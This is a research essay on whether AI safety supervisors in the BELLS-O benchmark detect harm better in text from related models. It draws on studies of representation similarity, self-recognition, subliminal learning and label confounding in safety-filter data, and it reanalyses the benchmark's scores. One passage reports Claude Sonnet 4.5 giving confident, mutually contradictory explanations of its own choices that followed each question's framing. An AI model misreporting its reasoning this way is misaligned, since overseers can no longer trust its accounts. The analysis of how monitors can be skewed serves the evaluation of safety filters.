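Waibl and colleagues' wording suggests that they mean the internal vectors. To compare the geometry of two models, researchers give both the same texts and record the vector each model assigns to each text. They then compare the texts' relative positions in one model with those in the other. They can't compare the vectors directly because the models may use different numbers of dimensions, and no dimension in one corresponds to a particular dimension in the other.

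The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which applies it to 14 language models, gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables with one row per text, and each column's average has been subtracted from its entries. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly stretching either set of vectors leaves it unchanged.

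For example, if one model assigns three texts the numbers 1, 0 and −1 and another assigns them 2, 0 and −2, then YᵀX is 4, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 8, so the CKA is 16/16 = 1. The second model arranges the texts the same way, but on a larger scale. If it assigned them 1, −2 and 1 instead, YᵀX would be 0 and so would the CKA.

Another measure compares only neighbours. For each text, it finds the k closest texts according to each model and computes how much the two lists overlap. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes, the score is 1 when every text has the same neighbours in both models and 0 when no neighbours match.

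Related models do tend to be similar on such measures. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found substantial CKA between the middle layers of Pythia models of different sizes. But unrelated models can be similar too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of models from seven families. Unrelated pairs had an average CKA of 0.718, and none scored below 0.5. After a correction for bias in the estimate, some unrelated pairs still scored as high as related ones.

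The result depends on which part of the model is measured. *AttnDiff* (2026) applied CKA to models' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Fine-tuned, pruned and merged descendants of Llama 2 7B remained similar to it, while models from other families all scored low. A model's internals can therefore show which models it is related to, but the general layout of its vectors is a poor guide.

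The broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) makes the difficulty worse. According to this hypothesis, capable models converge on a shared representation of the world despite different designs and training data. If that were fully true, every good supervisor would share the generator's representation, and a Mistral supervisor would have no advantage on text from a Mistral generator.

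Recent papers have weakened the evidence for the hypothesis but not eliminated it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making models deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from random re-pairings of the data, and most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves had found only a very weak trend with CKA.

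Much of this dispute concerns language models and vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with a vision model became much weaker when the collection grew from 1,024 items to a million. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the link holds for newer models if the image captions are clean and informative. It also found much higher agreement between models that handle the same kind of data. A supervisor and a generator both handle text, so we should expect considerable agreement whether or not they are related.

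Even if related models represent texts similarly, that would not be enough to support the fingerprint explanation. A high similarity score means that two models arrange a set of texts alike, which they could do by sorting the texts by topic and ignoring the author. The explanation requires that the supervisor represent a related model's text distinctively, and that this difference affect its judgment of whether the text is harmful.

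*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) provides partial evidence that it can. The study had models summarise news articles and compared the results with human summaries of the same articles. The models' internal activations contained a strong linear signal that separated their own summaries from the human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But a trained classifier extracted the signal, and since the comparison was with human writing, the signal may mark machine-written text in general rather than a model's own writing.

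### Do models recognise their own text?

Self-recognition experiments come closer to the situation of a zero-shot supervisor, because a model has to judge a text from an instruction alone. They are also an easier test, because the judge and the writer are the same model rather than two related ones. If a model cannot recognise its own writing, one would expect a related model to do worse.

The early results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found some ability in several models to recognise their own text, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models just picked whichever answer they judged best. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text on a range of tasks, while the base version did poorly. They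 also found a direction among the assistant's internal vectors that controlled this judgement, and adding it could make the model judge an arbitrary text to be its own. This is the closest thing in this literature to an "author" direction, though it tracks the model's judgement about authorship, which can be wrong.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. Ten models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. Each model then had to name the author of every text from a list of the ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% on both collections, where chance is 10%. The models attributed 94.0% of the shorter texts and 97.7% of the longer ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of each collection. Some of the reasoning was unhelpful, as when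 GPT-5 ruled itself out as a candidate because it "isn't released yet".

The models did no better on a yes-or-no version. They averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. Longer texts contain more evidence, so a model using the fingerprint should have done better on them.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They tested up to 21 models on four kinds of text and found that accuracy depends heavily on how the text is presented. Models did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the text appeared inside a user's message than when it appeared as their own earlier reply.

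Much of the apparent recognition was a preference for quality. Models tended to claim the better text as their own, so they did well against weaker writers and fell below chance against stronger ones. To separate recognition from this preference, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a writer of equal standing in Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. When a model judged a single text inside a user's message, the setup closest to a supervisor's, the estimate was above chance for 19 of 23 model configurations, and the uncertainty interval excluded chance for all 19. So some of the recognition seems to be real. However, when they restricted the data to writers of nearly equal standing, too few samples remained for a firm answer.

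Reasoning models did best on answers to safety-related questions, with one exception. This result may not support the BELLS-O explanation, because Waibl and colleagues turned their supervisors' reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

Neither of these two large experiments tested whether models recognise text by related models. St. Amand and colleagues list the definition of "self" (the same model, the same family or any AI) among the things they did not vary. A model could also recognise its own text by using information that a related model lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model might compare a text with its internal record of what it had intended to write. That could work within a conversation, but a supervisor has no such record for text written by another model, related or not.

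### Subliminal learning

Training experiments on subliminal learning provide another kind of evidence. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In the standard experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that is not a number and fine-tune a student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

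Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that had started from different initial weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. This would be a precedent for the BELLS-O explanation, because text could then carry a signal that people cannot see and that only models related to its author respond to.

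Two papers from 2026 dispute how the effect works. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

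The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With the same system prompt as in training, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with Pythia-160M, a much smaller base model. They found the effect even when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not necessary. They also paired teachers and students that differed in various respects, and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group:

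| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two unrelated families | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary either. But they clearly help, since the median gain between identical models is more than ten times the median gain between unrelated families.

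Related teachers lost their advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities rather than its text. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of its preference than one built from the student's own base. The table is more relevant to a supervisor, which sees only text.

These results show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is in larger assistants, where Nief and colleagues found it fragile. Tang and colleagues often got their strongest results between different Pythia models after long training that also damaged the students' general ability.

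Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be very simple. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and the random lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in Pythia, much of the hidden signal is a skew in how often each number appears, which is the same sort of trace that identifies most authors.

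The geometry of a model's internal vectors also seems to affect which traits it picks up. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" shifts a teacher's internal vectors. They then added that shift to the vectors of an untrained student and recorded how its answers changed. Across twelve settings, these changes correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 with what students learned from the teacher's data. However, in 75.3% of cases some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald produced a student that favoured green. All their teachers and students started from the same model, so the experiments cannot show what happens between related models with different starting points.

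Supervision differs from subliminal learning in a way that seriously weakens the analogy between them. In the standard subliminal learning experiment, a student trains on about 10,000 examples, each of which adjusts its weights slightly, whereas a supervisor reads one message with its weights fixed. Subliminal learning makes it more plausible that a model's text contains something that related models are especially sensitive to, but a signal that takes thousands of training examples to have a visible effect may have none in a single reading.

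### The BELLS-O story experiment

Waibl and colleagues ran a small experiment that involved no training. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a short summary of atomic weapons and then, in the same conversation, for an unrelated story of 50 to 100 words about a boy called Bobby riding a bike in Austria. For comparison, they made the same story request in a fresh conversation. They then showed both stories, without the summary, to a new instance of the model and asked which seemed more threatening.

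Waibl and colleagues tried ten scenarios and showed each pair of stories in both orders. In every scenario, Sonnet 4.5 picked the story that had followed the dangerous topic. If it had favoured one story from each pair at random, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 1,024. When the first topic was bananas, its choices were no better than chance. They conclude that the first topic leaves a trace in the story only if it engages something related to safety inside the model.

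A simpler explanation is that talk of weapons may make the prose that follows slightly tenser, which any attentive reader might notice. In the published example, the boy in the story written after the weapons summary "pedaled hard" over rattling cobblestones and skidded to a stop, while the boy in the other story coasted past wildflowers and a cow. Bananas would not make a story tenser, so the control fits this explanation just as well. The control does rule out the possibility that a story seems more threatening merely because it was the second task in a conversation. Tests with human readers or many unrelated models would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Waibl and colleagues report only single trials with a Qwen and a Mistral model, both of which also responded to the first topic.

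More importantly, Sonnet 4.5 wrote both stories in each pair, so they have the same author fingerprint, but the conversation before each one was different. The experiment tests whether a model can detect traces of that hidden context, which is a different ability from recognising an author.

Family relationship alone does not explain the smaller Claude Haiku's results either. Haiku picked out the right story when Sonnet had written the pair, but not reliably when Haiku itself had. If accuracy depended on closeness to the author, Haiku should have done best on its own stories. Perhaps Sonnet's text carries a stronger trace. Tang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in subliminal learning, where Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

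Waibl and colleagues present these results as exploratory. The effect was weaker on Sonnet 4.6, and across model families it was fragile and depended on providers' default settings.

A follow-up experiment tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could explain its choices, this time about which of two stories was evaluating it. After the model answered, the conversation was continued from that point in seven separate branches, each with a different question. Some questions accepted the answer, and others challenged it or suggested another source for the cue. The model gave seven confident explanations that disagreed with each other. They followed the wording of the question, and when the question disputed the choice, the model justified the opposite one. When shown all seven, it picked the explanation that admitted uncertainty as the most honest.

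This was one small test of one model, but it is a good reason not to ask a supervisor whether it noticed a fingerprint. It also slightly weakens the negative results on self-recognition, because a model that cannot name the author of a text may still respond differently to it. Researchers would have to look for that difference in the model's labels.

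## How would recognising the author raise a detection score?

A supervisor that recognises a message's author still has to decide whether the message is harmful. Ministral 3B may have responded to the fingerprint of a related Mistral model, but this would raise its detection rate only if it made Ministral more likely to answer "harmful". Recognising the style could also have made that answer less likely, because most of what Mistral models write is harmless.

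Waibl and colleagues don't settle how recognising the author would raise a detection score, but several explanations are plausible. The supervisor may have learned to associate the author's style with harm, it may interpret familiar text more reliably, it may share the generator's concept of harm, or it may detect traces of the internal state the generator was in when it wrote harmful text.

### When the author gives away the label

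Author-label confounding is a dataset flaw in which an item's author predicts its correct label. Suppose a language model writes some of a test's harmful messages and people write all the benign ones. Every machine-written item is then harmful, so a supervisor could correctly flag those items just because they look machine-written. The BELLS-O test of user requests has this flaw because it contains no synthetic benign requests.

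In shortcut learning, a model relies on features that predict the label in its data but are unrelated to what the label means. These features are called dataset artefacts. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case from tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models could answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in them.

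A confounded test raises a supervisor's score only if the supervisor already associates the author with harm, because the supervisor learns nothing from the test. If that author wrote none of the benign items, the test cannot show that the supervisor would also wrongly flag benign text by the same author.

Training can teach a detector such an association well. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on true articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. On the larger of their two datasets, the detectors caught 97.9% to 99.9% of the fake articles by ChatGPT, but only 56.4% to 78.0% of the fake articles by people.

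The near-perfect scores were misleading because the detectors had largely learned to flag text written by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the detectors classified only 24.2% to 58.0% of them as true. Su and colleagues then added true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT to the training data, and the figure rose to between 89.5% and 95.1%. All ten detectors also became better at catching fake articles written by people, by 5.9 to 13.2 percentage points. The shortcut had apparently kept them from learning more useful signs of fake news.

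Training data for safety filters can have the same flaw. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, note that developers often use safety-trained models to write the harmless responses and unaligned models to write the harmful ones. They audited WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, and found that 10,651 of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 0.58% of the refusals were labelled "harmful". Refusing, a typical habit of safety-trained models, therefore almost determines the label.

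Adding safe examples from another model only partly solves this. A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 safe responses written by Google's Gemma 2 27B. These made the safe examples more varied, but unless Gemma also wrote some of the harmful ones, Gemma's style now predicts the safe label.

A specialised supervisor such as WildGuard could easily have learned to associate an author with harm in this way. The case is weaker for Ministral 3B, a general model that Waibl and colleagues used zero-shot. But general models do associate some surface features with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 general models pairs of responses that differed only in a detail irrelevant to safety, and asked which response was safer or whether they were tied. When the detail was an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic version was 97 points on a scale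 from −100 to 100. Two Mistral models had net preferences of 39 and 40 points. Cohere's Command R preferred the version without the apology, scoring −49.

Models often apologise when they refuse, so they could plausibly learn to connect apologies with safety. A general model has a much less obvious reason to connect the style of a Mistral model with harm. The judges disagreed even about apologies, so a recognised style might not push every supervisor in the same direction.

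### A toy model

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much such an association could matter. A supervisor gives every message a harm score and flags it if the score is above a fixed threshold. The scores of harmful and benign messages each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the benign average is lower. The threshold is 1.28 below the harmful average and 2.05 above the benign one.

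Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. The detection rate is Φ(1.28) = 90%, and the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.05) = 2%.

If the supervisor adds 0.4 to the score of every message by a related author, it detects Φ(1.68) = 95.4% of that author's harmful messages. It also wrongly flags 1 − Φ(1.65) = 4.9% of any benign messages that author wrote. But if people wrote all the benign messages in the test, the false-positive rate stays at 2%, so the supervisor appears to have improved.

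The effect on the whole test is smaller. If 35% of the harmful items are synthetic, overall detection rises to 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 95.4% = 91.9%, and even perfect detection of the synthetic items would raise it only to 93.5%. To gain three points overall, the supervisor would have to detect 98.6% of the synthetic items, which requires a shift of about 0.9. That shift would raise the false-positive rate on the same author's benign messages to about 13%, so an effect large enough to change a ranking should be easy to see there.

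A supervisor's synthetic gap is its detection rate on synthetic harmful items minus its rate on harmful items from other sources. In the example it is 5.4 points. The family excess is the part of this gap found only in supervisors related to the generator.

The size of the gap also depends on how much room a supervisor has to improve. The same shift of 0.4 would raise a supervisor's detection rate from 60% to 74.3%, but from 98% to only 99.3%. A fair estimate of the family excess therefore requires comparing supervisors that do about equally well on the other harmful items.

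### Familiar text

A related model can usually predict the generator's text better than an unrelated one, and it might also judge that text more reliably. In the toy model, this would reduce the spread of the scores without changing their averages. If the standard deviation fell to 0.76 for the related author's messages, the supervisor would again detect 95.4% of the harmful ones but wrongly flag only 0.3% of the benign ones. Familiarity can therefore produce the same detection rate as a learned association with harm, but it lowers the false positive rate, while the association raises it.

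Reading more reliably helps the supervisor only with kinds of harm that it usually recognises. If its average score for some kind of harm is below the threshold, reading more reliably will make it miss that kind more consistently.

There is some indirect evidence that familiarity helps. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that models tended to do a task better when the prompt describing it had lower perplexity. But the study varied the wording of the prompt, which for a supervisor mostly means the question about harm. That question is the same for every message in a test, so the finding is only weak evidence that a familiar message is easier to judge.

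Classifiers trained on synthetic text offer closer evidence. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort film reviews, news and spam. Classifiers whose training data included synthetic text were more confident about the correct labels of new synthetic texts. From a classifier's average confidence on 200 such texts, Wu and colleagues correctly identified whether its training data had included synthetic text 86.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. When synthetic text was included, it made up between 10% and 100% of the training data. The generators had written examples for every label, so recognising the author would not reveal the label. This suggests that experience with generated text can help a model judge more of it, although these classifiers gained that experience by training on the task.

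Search models respond to how familiar a text is, even without examples labelled by author. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents with more or less random word choice, which changed their perplexity but largely preserved their meaning. One search model gave the low-perplexity versions higher relevance scores in all three collections tested. A further analysis, designed to remove the influence of meaning, found a significant effect in ten of 18 combinations of search model and collection. In all ten, the effect favoured the less surprising text, though it was fairly weak.

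Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict text and learning to find relevant documents change a model in partly similar ways. If so, a model could acquire a bias towards familiar text from human text alone. The search models overrated familiar documents, so their preference was a bias rather than a result of better reading. A supervisor with a similar bias might rate familiar text as more normal and therefore less harmful, which would lower its detection rate.

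*Mind the Gap* (2025) points against a benefit from familiar style. It describes a classifier trained on conversations between people to identify what a speaker wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote messages to a chatbot to resemble the training conversations more closely. The classifier's accuracy fell by 1.9% relative to its accuracy on the original messages, perhaps because the rewriting removed subtle clues to what the user meant.

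### Shared ideas of harm

A generator determines what its examples are about as well as how they are worded. If asked for requests involving fraud, it might produce many about phishing emails and fake invoices but none about crop insurance. A related supervisor learned from much of the same data, so it probably recognises the generator's typical cases easily. The cases it would miss may be missing from the generated data too, in which case they don't lower its score.

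Suppose a supervisor detects 90 of 100 harmful requests that represent the full range of real ones. If the generator would never produce five of the ten that the supervisor misses, a test built from the generator's requests contains only the other 95. The supervisor still detects 90, so its score rises to 94.7%, even though it judges each request as before and does not need to recognise the author.

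Even if paraphrasing removed all of the generator's style, the supervisor would still benefit from sharing the generator's ideas of harm. A reworded request about phishing is still about phishing, and rewording doesn't add a request about crop insurance that the generator never wrote.

Generators leave gaps in the data they write. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), generated abuse data often reflect each model's tendency to avoid writing about certain kinds of harm. An uncensored generator should avoid less, but removing refusals does not make it more inventive.

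Related models can also share weaknesses. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that a language model and a small classifier trained on its labels both did worse on rare categories. The weakness may have passed from the language model to the classifier, but rare categories are hard for most models, so the result is only suggestive.

Synthetic items can also be easier for every supervisor, related or not. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two human-written reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Of the generated questions they checked, 72.8% were valid for the negation test and 88.7% for the quantities test. Language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones because they followed the guidelines better. But the models tested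 found the generated versions easier and ranked differently on the two versions, which checking the items for validity would not have revealed.

Wu and colleagues offer a possible reason. A generator asked for an example of a given label tends to produce a clear one, so the categories are easier to separate than in real data. This would give most supervisors a synthetic gap without any family excess. Ministral 3B's lead therefore means little until we know how much unrelated supervisors gained from the same items.

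### Traces of the generator's state

A generator might also leave subtle traces of a dangerous subject in its wording, beyond what the text openly says. The main evidence for this is the BELLS-O experiment with the bicycle stories. A supervisor could detect such a trace without having learned to associate the author with harm, because the trace itself would relate to harm.

Recognising the author probably adds little to the score in an ordinary test of requests. A harmful request usually makes its purpose plain, so a faint trace of the author in the wording could change only a verdict that was already close. Sonnet also had two stories to compare, whereas a supervisor sees one message. Waibl and colleagues found the effect more reliable in longer stories and when the writer had more freedom of style, and short requests leave little room for style.

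If these traces matter, the generator's benign messages should cause extra false positives only when it wrote them in a harmful context. A learned association with the author would cause extra false positives whatever the context.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A larger test of the same kind would not settle the question. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this point for models that read stock charts. One model uses a specific pattern in the chart, and another just assumes that the recent trend will continue. In real charts, the pattern and the trend usually occur together.

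Suppose a model that detects harm and a model that recognises the author give different answers in only a share ε of cases. Wang constructs a situation in which any method of telling the two models apart from m ordinary cases has a worst-case error of at least ½(1 − mε). With 380 cases and ε = 0.001, that is 31%, compared with 50% for guessing. If every synthetic item in a safety test is harmful, ε is zero for those items, and adding more of them does not help distinguish the two models.

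Changing one feature while keeping the other fixed works much better. With n matched pairs, the error is at most exp(−nδ²/2), where δ measures how strongly the pattern-reading model responds to the change. For δ = 0.2 and 200 pairs, this bound is less than 2%. In a safety test, this would mean varying the harm while keeping the author fixed, or the reverse.

Four such changes would help to separate the explanations. In the table, "advantage" means the family excess:

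| Explanation | The generator also writes benign items | People write requests on the generator's subjects | An unrelated model paraphrases the items | An unrelated model generates new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association between author and harm | More false positives | Advantage disappears | Advantage shrinks | Advantage disappears |
| Familiar text | As many false positives, or fewer | Advantage disappears | Advantage shrinks | Advantage passes to the new generator's relatives |
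| Shared ideas of harm | Little change | Advantage remains | Advantage remains | Advantage passes to the new generator's relatives |
| Traces of the generator's state | More false positives only if it wrote them in a harmful context | Advantage disappears | Advantage probably shrinks | Depends on who can read the new generator's traces |

Benign items written by the same generator are the most informative addition to the test, because they help distinguish whether the supervisor associates the generator's style with harm or is just familiar with it. The requests written by people need to cover the same specific subjects as the generated ones, not just the same broad category, because if people chose their own examples of fraud, the ideas would change along with the style.

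Paraphrasing mainly separates shared ideas of harm from the other three explanations, but a supervisor's score may also drop because the paraphrase is less clearly harmful, whoever wrote the original. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which uses a language model to rewrite reviews in the styles of particular authors, warns that rewriting could change the correct label of a lukewarm review. Unrelated supervisors must therefore judge the same paraphrases, to show how much of any drop isn't caused by the supervisor being related to the model that wrote the data.

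Changing the generator may not be enough if the new one follows the same instructions. Habibullah and colleagues studied a benchmark that tests whether a search model can find a Gemini model's rewording of a maths problem. They trained one copy of a search model on pairs that a Qwen model had written with the benchmark's published prompt, and another on the same number of pairs that algebra software had produced and checked.

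On the easiest part of the benchmark, the first copy ranked the right problem first 62.4% of the time and the second 17.1%, a lead of 45.3 points. On problems that people had published in two languages, the lead was only 9.7 points, and both copies did worse than the untrained model. The first copy had mostly learned what the benchmark's versions look like, even though its training examples came from a different company's model.

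Part of the lead came from machine-written text in general. Training on rewrites made with one unrelated prompt recovered 30 of the 45 points, and training on rewrites made with another recovered 22. Paraphrases made by translating the problems into another language and back recovered fewer than two. But 15 to 25 points, depending on the comparison, required the benchmark's own prompt. These models had trained on matching examples, and a zero-shot supervisor may not have. Still, a test maker who wants to know whether an advantage depends on the generator's family should change the prompt as well as the model.

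## What did the BELLS-O benchmark find?

Waibl and colleagues made one of these four changes after their first run. They paraphrased the synthetic items with models from outside the Mistral family and retested the supervisors. Ministral 3B's detection rate on user requests fell from about 97% to about 94%, and no other supervisor's score changed much. This fall is the main evidence that a fingerprint raised a safety filter's score, but the team published little about the first run, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the scores it released later.

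### The test data

The input test, which checks whether supervisors recognise harmful requests, has 1,400 prompts:

| Source | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the team | 300 | 100 |
| Taken from existing datasets | 420 | 200 |
| Synthetic | 380 | 0 |

Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition wrote all the synthetic prompts. For each harm category, it first sorted a set of example prompts by subject and then wrote new prompts covering a similar range of subjects. The team wrote the examples by hand, except those for harm to minors, which came from an existing dataset. In most categories, Dolphin Mistral produced 60 candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed them to 40, and the team chose 30 of those.

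Of the eleven categories of synthetic prompts, harm to minors has 70 prompts, "integrity and quality", which covers cheating, plagiarism and spam, has 40, and the other nine have 30 each. A supervisor that is good at recognising harm to minors will therefore do slightly better on the synthetic prompts, whichever model wrote them.

The output test has 1,000 harmful and 300 benign responses to requests from the input test. Here the same generator wrote both the harmful and the benign responses, and another model then paraphrased them.

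The released scores for almost every supervisor are averages over five runs. Repeating a run hardly changed the results, so most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. Ministral 3B's detection rate on the input test, for example, is 92.9%, with a 95% interval from 91.2% to 94.3%.

### How closely are the two models related?

The supervisor with the suspicious score was ministral-3b-2512, the smallest model in Mistral's Ministral 3 series. According to *Ministral 3*, Mistral shrank the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 to this size in three rounds. In each round, it removed some layers and fit the model's internal vectors into fewer dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. At the end of each round, it trained the smaller model to match the original's predictions.

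This procedure makes overlapping representational geometry more plausible than it would be for two models that only share a developer. The analysis keeps the directions that best distinguish the larger model's vectors, and the training brings the smaller model's predictions closer to those of Mistral Small 3.1. But Ministral 3B is far from an exact copy. Its base version correctly answered 59.2% of questions on a factual knowledge test, compared with 79.3% for the original, and scored higher than the original on a mathematics test (60.1% against 55.8%).

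In the final stage of training, Mistral turned the base model into an assistant by training it to match a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral then had the assistant write pairs of responses and trained it towards whichever response a separate model rated higher. The model that judged the BELLS-O prompts may therefore have got much of its style from Mistral Medium 3.

The generator has a slightly different starting point. According to the model card by Dolphin (2025), it is based on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. Hugging Face's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, a page for a copy of the model, instead lists Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501. Both entries can be correct if the second refers to the base model from which the Instruct model was trained.

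Neither the technical report nor the model card documents how the "2501" models relate to Mistral Small 3.1. Their names and equal size suggest that Mistral Small 3.1 is an update of the "2501" models, in which case the generator and Ministral 3B have a common ancestor. The two are related in the broad sense that the same developer made both, but it is unknown how much style they share.

The input test included three other supervisors from the Mistral family: Mistral Large 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral. If an advantage comes from the family, it should appear in more than one member.

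### The first run

Paraphrasing changed only the 380 synthetic prompts. Assuming the first run used the same 1,100 harmful prompts, a fall of three percentage points in Ministral 3B's detection rate means 33 fewer detections. If all 33 came from the synthetic prompts, its detection rate on those prompts fell by 8.7 points. Both published rates are rounded, so the true fall could be from 22 to 44 detections, or 5.8 to 11.6 points.

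This would be a large effect, but the released runs rule it out. In those runs, Ministral 3B detected 91.2% of the 720 harmful prompts that were not synthetic, or about 657. If it had also detected every synthetic prompt, its total would have been 1,037, or 94.3%, so even a very strong fingerprint could not have raised its detection rate to 97%.

To reach 97%, Ministral 3B must have detected at least 687 of the other 720 prompts, or 95.4%. That is 30 more than in the released runs, even though paraphrasing did not change those prompts, so something else about the first run must have been different. Waibl and colleagues say they used an earlier evaluation setup but do not list the differences.

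The same arithmetic gives an odd result after paraphrasing, a negative synthetic gap for Ministral 3B. Suppose the model detected all 380 synthetic prompts in the first run and 95.4% of the others. With 33 fewer detections after paraphrasing, it would have detected 347, or 91.3%, and its gap would have fallen from +4.6 points to −4.1. If it had missed some synthetic prompts in the first run, it must have detected more of the others, and the gap after paraphrasing would have been lower still. Even the most favourable rounding gives a gap slightly below zero.

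In the released runs, which used the later setup, Ministral 3B's gap on the paraphrased prompts is +4.9, meaning it finds the synthetic prompts easier than the rest. Under the earlier setup, paraphrasing seems to have made them harder than the rest. Removing an unfair advantage would not do that by itself unless the synthetic prompts were harder to begin with, so part of the fall may have had another cause.

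Changes in setup can move a score by this much. In a separate comparison of three instructions for general-purpose supervisors, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the input test ranged from 86.1% to 93.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. The supervisor ThinkGuard scored nine points higher in the released runs than in a run six months earlier, mainly because the team changed how its program read ThinkGuard's replies.

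Ministral 3B scored 93.5% in that run six months earlier, close to both the "about 94%" reported after paraphrasing and the released 92.9%. The "about 94%" may come from that same run, though Waibl and colleagues do not say so. If it does, the same setup gave both the "about 94%" and the 97%, and its differences from the released setup must have nearly cancelled out in the total.

The fall is better evidence than either rate alone, because the team appears to have used the same setup before and after paraphrasing. But the paper gives no breakdown by source for the unparaphrased data, and it lists the first run among "preliminary runs not reported in the paper". Without that breakdown, readers can't calculate the synthetic gap before paraphrasing for Ministral 3B or any other supervisor, or the family excess that the fingerprint explanation predicts.

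It is also unclear how large a change the team would have called material. A one-point change in the total score corresponds to 11 prompts, or 2.9 points on the synthetic part, so the other Mistral supervisors could have lost a modest advantage there without anyone noticing it in their overall scores.

### Scores after paraphrasing

Paraphrasing eliminates Ministral 3B's wide lead on the input test. Qwen3Guard 8B now leads with 94.9%, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 93.5%, Granite Guardian with 93.1%, and Ministral 3B and PolyGuard-Qwen with 92.9% each. Ministral 3B is still a strong supervisor, and its difference from the leader is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

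The released data include each supervisor's detection rate by source, which makes it possible to look for a remaining family excess. These are the results for ten of the 24 supervisors:

| Supervisor | Mistral family | Hand-written | Existing datasets | Synthetic | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 41.9% | 69.2% | 77.4% | +19.6 |
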